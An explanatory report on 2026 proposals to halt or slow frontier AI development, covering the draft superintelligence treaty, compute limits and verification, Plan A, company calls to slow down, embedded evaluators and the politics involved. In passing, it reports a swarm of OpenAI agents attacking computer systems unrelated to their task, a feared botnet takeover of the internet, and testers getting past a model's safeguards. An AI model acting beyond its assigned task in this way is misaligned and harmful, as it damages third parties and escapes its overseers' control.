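The statement gives no way to tell when work on better AI becomes work on superintelligence, and the definition of superintelligence also varies. The institute's announcement describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble, as reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses "essentially all". A system could meet the first description years before the second.

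In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion, or wanted rules but no halt.

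### American and Chinese leadership

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to judge whether a system meets that definition, because the draft treaty counts any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The United States and China would lead the treaty because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the treaty aims to include every country. Only members could buy AI chips or keep large numbers of them, and non-members would face export controls and sanctions.

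The two governments would form an executive council in which each has a veto. A technical body would run the inspections, and in an emergency its director could immediately tighten a limit for up to thirty days.

Neither government is close to agreeing to this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. NIPP (2026), another American think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, but they think it would emerge if leaders believed there was even a 10% chance of extinction.

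In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer and former minister Hunt gives military powers a more self-interested reason to agree. The advantage superintelligence might bring in war tempts them, but they are also putting AI into their own forces and could lose control of those forces. That reason would apply to China as much as to the United States, although a government that trusts its engineers may not find it persuasive.

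### The limits on training and chips

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

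Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards these totals, so a developer could not avoid the limits by shifting compute to that later stage of training. The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the amount of computation leading developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The middle band would give the two governments a lot of commercial power. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors from both governments, and either government could refuse.

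To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Companies would still own their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect few hobbyists.

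Sixteen chips are too few to break the ban quickly. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, 16 of them manage:

**16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second**

At that speed, a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume conditions more favourable to the cheat, with chips that use lower-precision numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and run at 50% of capacity. Those assumptions cut the times to 7.3 days and two years.

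Larger secret clusters are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and power use, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Plenty of chips are available, since they estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The low ceiling helps, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should still be far from superintelligence, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same 1,000 chips almost eight years.

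Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power use, or rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it gives the same result. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. If inspectors could not determine what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

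### Existing models and armies

Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date, because AI already helps to build its successors. A data centre that only runs old models could be used to design a new one. To detect this, inspectors would have to look at what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking for training runs. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would happen if governments waited.

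Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft does not exempt the armed forces. A military data centre with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to accept verification, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Verification there could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair. Those members could also suspect that a military site with fewer inspectors was the best place to hide a forbidden training run.

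No article restricts weapons as such. An army could put existing models into its targeting software, and could train a small model for a drone without telling anyone if the run stayed below 10^22 FLOP. A possible path to the treaty, sketched alongside the draft, begins with limits on military use. In the first stage, the United States and China would build on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The ban on training would come three stages later.

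### Enforcement, including force

A country that suspects cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the executive council would have to approve each request unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The suspected country would also have a say in choosing the inspectors. These rules give some support to NIPP's fear that China would obstruct enforcement.

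Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely heavily on its own spies and on informers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. If a country kept breaking the rules, the others would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, use no more force than necessary and stop when the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also use these powers against countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which is a very broad reading, since the supposed attack would be a training run. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. But China and the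 United States could answer a strike with nuclear weapons, so force is least credible against the two countries best able to build superintelligence.

### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under the treaty, a 10^24 run after two years would produce a model as good as one from a 9 × 10^24 run at the start, and after four years it would match a starting run of about 8 × 10^25. Soon after that, a 10^22 run, which needs no approval, would produce a model as good as the ones the treaty had banned at the start.

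Governments could lower the limits to compensate, but not for long. To hold capability constant, they would have to reduce the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. By the third year a single H100 would exceed the limit, and inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

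So the draft restricts research too. Members would have to control or forbid work on these subjects:

- Better ways to train general-purpose models
- Ways to spread training over many small sites
- Better methods of making AI chips
- Faster or more efficient chip designs

The draft treaty would still allow research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as the research did not also make AI more capable in general.

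That condition is hard to apply, because a discovery in one application can turn out to be useful everywhere. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a better way to translate text. A research inspector in 2017 might well have allowed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would normally take about two years.

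### Checking what researchers do

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training, because researchers need chips to test ideas but not to come up with them. According to an analysis reported in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers worked out about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without telling an inspector.

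But eight chips are often too few to show that an idea matters. Many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and some of the most important advances help much more at large scale. A secret laboratory would therefore eventually want a large cluster, where inspectors could read the code for each declared training run and look for methods unknown before the treaty. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it cannot reveal a method used only in a secret data centre.

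Scher lists 28 measures. Some are familiar, such as interviews, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures would need much more development, such as software that reads a laboratory's code and reports only suspected violations. The list also includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening people.

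Much of the treaty's effect would come from people obeying the law. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, and most would presumably comply with a ban and look for other jobs. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress continued at a tenth of the current rate, algorithms would take ten years to improve as much as they now do in one, so the limits would stay effective far longer.

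Automation could undo this advantage. At present a secret project needs both chips and skilled people, who could reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and remains uncertain how well countries could verify research limits. One proposed safeguard is to stop developers from building models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. This would not affect the capable models that companies already have.

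### Plan A and the shrinking time to respond

A different plan, *AI 2040*, would allow much more development before any halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released it on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and keep improving AI under joint supervision. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030.

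Each side would audit the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that at least 98.5% of each country's chips would be in sites that the other could inspect, with more auditors in the chip factories. If a country had ten million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a very large secret project. The argument for tolerating this is that such a project would be far behind the open ones. That argument is stronger under Plan A, where the open projects keep improving for years, than under a treaty that freezes them.

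The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long Plan A's pause could last before cheating became worthwhile. In his model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, which improves both by its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the time to catch up is roughly:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

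When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep buying chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The other country has to discover the cheating and resume its own work within that time.

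Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both sides keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A country whose cheating is discovered in time ends up in the race, with 1 point. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32%. When there is less time to discover the cheating, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Each country gains only 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not accept monitoring that costs more than that. With Gan's costs, the required monitoring exceeds this limit when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

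Other assumptions give different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

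These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and small changes to them change the result a lot. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because at the minimum level of monitoring a cheater would still have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart after the planned pause and still finish first. Cheating would therefore be worth as much as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead were very valuable, perhaps in a war.

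The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If two countries freeze their models but keep building data centres, each will be able to break out faster every year. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, much longer than most of the periods in the table. The draft treaty addresses this growth in compute better, because its executive council could cap yearly chip production and members could not research better chips. In Gan's model, the time to respond would not shrink if compute stopped growing. But a production cap would cost chip makers a lot of money, and both governments would have to agree to it.

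### Progress saved up for the end

Critics often object that a moratorium would only delay progress, which would then come all at once. Developers could spend the halt buying chips, collecting data and refining designs on small models. When the halt ended, they would train a system much more powerful than the last one anybody had studied. If compute kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, there would be about a thousand times as much of it after five years.

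Finke thinks this danger is greatest when the agreement has a fixed end date and developers expect it to lapse. Governments might then have to restrict developers' preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The draft treaty already restricts much of this preparation by limiting research and allowing a cap on chip production. Finke also envisions raising the compute limit gradually, so that developers could not immediately use everything they had saved. That seems the best reply, though it would work only if governments kept control of the process after the first increase.

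Safety research during the halt might offset faster progress afterwards. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though they restart with more chips. This assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its most advanced system. If the second country continues its less safe programme, the chance of a catastrophe after the pause is 79%. The benefit of waiting depends heavily on what happens after the restart, which a treaty about the halt may not cover.

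### Lost benefits and surveillance

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI, such as new treatments for diseases. Scher and colleagues concede this, but reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised tools, and that a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk that regulators accept from, say, a nuclear power station. This is a strong reply if the 10% is about right. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would conclude that the treaty lets many patients die for a very small reduction in risk.

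Supporters of Plan A can offer more economic benefits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the scenario still has "economic growth roughly doubling every year", although only 8% of Americans have a paying job by the middle of the 2030s. But the plan gets these benefits by letting AI become as good as the best human experts before pausing development, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent. They argue that AI able to automate its own development could find more efficient algorithms and so get round any limit on hardware.

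The surveillance needed to enforce a halt worries even people who agree with its aim. Governments would track researchers' jobs, interview them about their work and possibly monitor their computers. They could use the same powers against political opponents or research they dislike, as Scher acknowledges. Scher and colleagues take as a model the American nuclear secrecy law, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech.

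Their main answer is that superintelligence would threaten freedom more than the surveillance would. If a company built and controlled it, between one and ten people might end up with more power than any government. They also suggest narrowly limiting the inspectors' powers and making their work transparent. The comparison is fair, but it will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone else would have to accept definite surveillance to prevent a tyranny that might never happen. The less intrusive measures, such as protecting informers and tracking large shipments of chips, would be worth having even if governments never agreed on the rest.

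### How the halt would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of successful research on controlling AI, agreement among experts that the methods will work on superintelligence, protection against misuse, and a single AI project under international supervision. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They leave the details open. The superintelligence statement does too, since it does not specify which experts must agree or which country's public must approve.

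Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end such an agreement. Finke found none that sets criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most of those Finke describes ended or weakened because a country left. Japan gave notice that it was abandoning the 1922 limits on warships. The United States left a missile defence treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build the defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members still dispute that its withdrawal was valid.

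Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by how well they track the danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country and whether they have worked before:

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
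| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Every condition for ending the halt has a weakness. A lack of incidents under the limits does not show that AI would be safe without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. If ending the halt requires a global project that includes a certain country, that country can prolong the halt by refusing to join.

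Progress in safety is the measure that best matches the danger, but a council of experts would need a precise question to answer. Countries could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but they might reject the answer because they cared more about unemployment or were willing to take more risk. A practical test would be clearer, though it can also mislead. Finke describes a developer whose testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

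Finke's answer is the five-year agreement described earlier, in which a new organisation works out the conditions while the limits are in force. Those conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes control. The countries would vote on the conditions, so the organisation could not impose rules they found too lax or too strict.

The two proposals differ most in what happens if the countries cannot agree. Under the draft treaty the restrictions continue, because the United States and China must both consent to relax them. A country can leave only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters. Even then, the others may attack it if they think it is building superintelligence. Under Finke's plan the parties could let the limits lapse, and a country could leave after four months.

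Governments that are unsure about superintelligence would be much more likely to sign Finke's version, because they could get out of it. But the five years could end with no agreed test of safety, while developers who had known the date in advance were ready to start. The draft treaty avoids that, but it lets either of two governments keep the halt in place forever, even if that government wants it to continue only because it is behind.

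## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down

No leading laboratory agreed to the pause requested in the 2023 letter. In 2026 the heads of several of those laboratories said AI development had to slow down, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Their proposals were far milder than the draft treaty on superintelligence, and no company offered to stop training new models.

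### An option to pause, and tools for slowing down

On 4 June Anthropic published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), the company found that "the human role is narrowing at each step". It warned that this could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself more capable without much human help, but added, "We are not there yet."

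Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and society could catch up, but it did not call for a freeze. It thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped. An effective pause would require several large companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

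The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July with 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and the rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI.

To "pace" AI here means to slow it down on purpose. The signatories asked for the means to do this, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were worried specifically about AI that automates AI research, while the 2023 letter's organisers were worried about every model above a certain level.

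Some signatories added personal comments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The statement does not commit the signatories' employers to anything, which must have made it easier to sign. Still, several signatories run the research that a slowdown would restrict.

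### Amodei's two reasons

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Four days later, Amodei published the essay that introduced the debate's main proposal.

Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He was therefore proposing a slowdown rather than a moratorium, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

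One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. Outside measurements fit this claim. OpenAI has published data on how well its base models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR calculated from these figures that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The calculation doesn't show how much of the faster progress comes from AI doing the research.

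His other reason was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a large extrapolation from one case, which he supported by pointing out that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

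### The three steps

The first step in Amodei's plan is one a company can take alone. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies.

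Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need the government's support.

The last step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible. Amodei set out several levels of agreement, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself. Amodei argued that a country going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could become much safer.

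He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is rather generous to his plan. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the cap stayed fixed once both had reached it. A speed limit would let AI abilities keep growing, and inspectors would have to measure how quickly a laboratory's AI was improving, which is much harder to see from outside.

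### Who endorsed it

Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported Amodei within two days, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reported. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, according to the references in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

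The rival companies agreed unusually quickly, but their concrete promise was to give evaluators access, a much smaller concession than delaying a model. None of them specified what rate of progress would be too fast.

### The demand for a full moratorium

On 29 September a coalition of civil-society organisations went much further and called for a global moratorium. Its members work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. The call had more than 60 supporters, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, one of the signatories, published the full text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

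The coalition wanted an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. It welcomed the companies' new willingness to slow down as a significant admission, but thought it worth little without a law. "After each warning, companies return to accelerated development", it wrote, while governments keep discussing future rules. The signatories also objected to letting a few companies decide how much danger the public should accept. They pointed to harms that AI already causes or worsens, including mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

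Governments would impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement. Investors would stop financing frontier AI and press the companies they own to comply. The moratorium would end once five conditions were met. Among other things, independent assessors would have to certify models before release, companies would have to disclose their safety spending and their failed tests, and executives would face civil and criminal liability. Governments would also have to prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. That prohibition would presumably outlast the moratorium.

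The four calls of 2026 ask for quite different things:

| Date | Who | What they asked for | Would training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | An option to slow down or pause, together with rivals | Only under a future agreement |
| July | 1,386 employees | Tools for slowing automated AI research | No |
| 12 September | Amodei | Slower progress, with evaluators inside each company | No |
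| 29 September | Civil-society coalition | A moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Yes, immediately |

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, whereas the coalition's moratorium would also have companies stop deploying and selling theirs. The coalition defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but it gives no compute limit or test, so a company could not easily tell which of its products to withdraw.

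The coalition is right that Amodei's first step doesn't make any company slow down. Two weeks earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made much the same point in a letter reported by Global Issues, calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". But an immediate worldwide halt would need inspectors and records of who owns AI chips, and neither exists yet. Anthropic had at least asked in its June report for those to be in place first.

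### Self-interest

Critics had suspected Anthropic's motives since June, when some competitors and White House officials described its warnings as a way to slow rivals down. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, made the case at more length in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and, by Karpf's account, boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

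A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would keep the leader in front. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that a coordinated plan would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as a merit because companies are more likely to accept a plan that doesn't ruin them. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Even if the AI companies had bad motives for calling for a slowdown, their technology would be no less dangerous. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people cannot trust "self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation.

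Karpf's point about banks is harder to answer. He argued that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR can publish its findings but cannot fine Anthropic, and the company can decide to carry on.

A draft law that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress made the suspicion worse. Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was privately asking for looser rules than its public calls for restraint suggested.

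### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers could complain that they were paying for worse products than competition would have produced. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, almost immediately after the calls to slow down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Praising one another's ideas on social media is not necessarily an agreement, but the suit gives the executives' lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing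 details.

Some critics think the companies want the waiver for other purposes. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in the subtitle of *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption before addressing AI safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

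Altman's remark is correct about evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own. It is much less convincing about a joint limit on progress, which is the part of the plan that would slow AI down. A law could avoid most of the difficulty, because if the government ordered every company to stay under the same limit, the companies would not need to make a deal with one another.

### China and the cost of waiting

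US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks giving China a decisive advantage. Amodei shares part of this worry, writing that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The risk from a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. The draft treaty's supporters estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If the estimate still holds, the United States could not get that much time by acting alone without losing its lead, so his last and hardest step would also have to succeed.

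The essay *America First* questions whether China could catch up. In its subtitle, it claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could pace AI without anyone's agreement. This may be possible if Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American ones, since they would then slow down too. But copying still closes the gap while the leader waits. In Gan's model, which accounts for copying, a follower six months behind a stopped leader catches up in twelve months.

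Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, asking why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. That question weakens the case for racing, though a government that fears its rival may be unwilling to wait for an answer.

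A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. He replies that moving too fast is reckless, and that pacing gives up only part of the speed. The objection applies much more strongly to the coalition's moratorium, which has no end date and would also withdraw existing models.

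### What the companies did next

Anthropic had begun giving METR access by 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under Anthropic's new access arrangements, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible aim for a company that wants everyone to go slower, but it means readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR could at least disclose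 that Anthropic had removed material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had proposed standards for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum letter. They wrote that evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also wrote that companies should admit several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements. Full editorial control is hard for an evaluator to keep if the company has the right to remove evidence.

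OpenAI moved later and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment it had made to the White House.

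Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model family, on 12 October. Anthropic followed in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the test in October 2025.

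None of this breaks Amodei's promise, because he never offered to stop releasing models. Anthropic may have gone faster without the new policy, but outsiders cannot tell without a stated rate to compare with. Measuring such a rate is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on the abilities that matter most for automating AI research.

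### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump's government had some safeguards before Amodei's essay. An executive order in early June gave officials 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release. But Trump resisted the calls to slow down, and his government did not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But a White House body called the SI Force later told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Washington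 has thus adopted the auditing in Amodei's plan but not the slowdown.

Trump said in June that he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing. There is little sign that the talks have led either government towards limiting the speed of AI development. In September, world leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing AI development. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their call in *Statement* (2026), but also wanted practical solutions.

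### The bills in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones.

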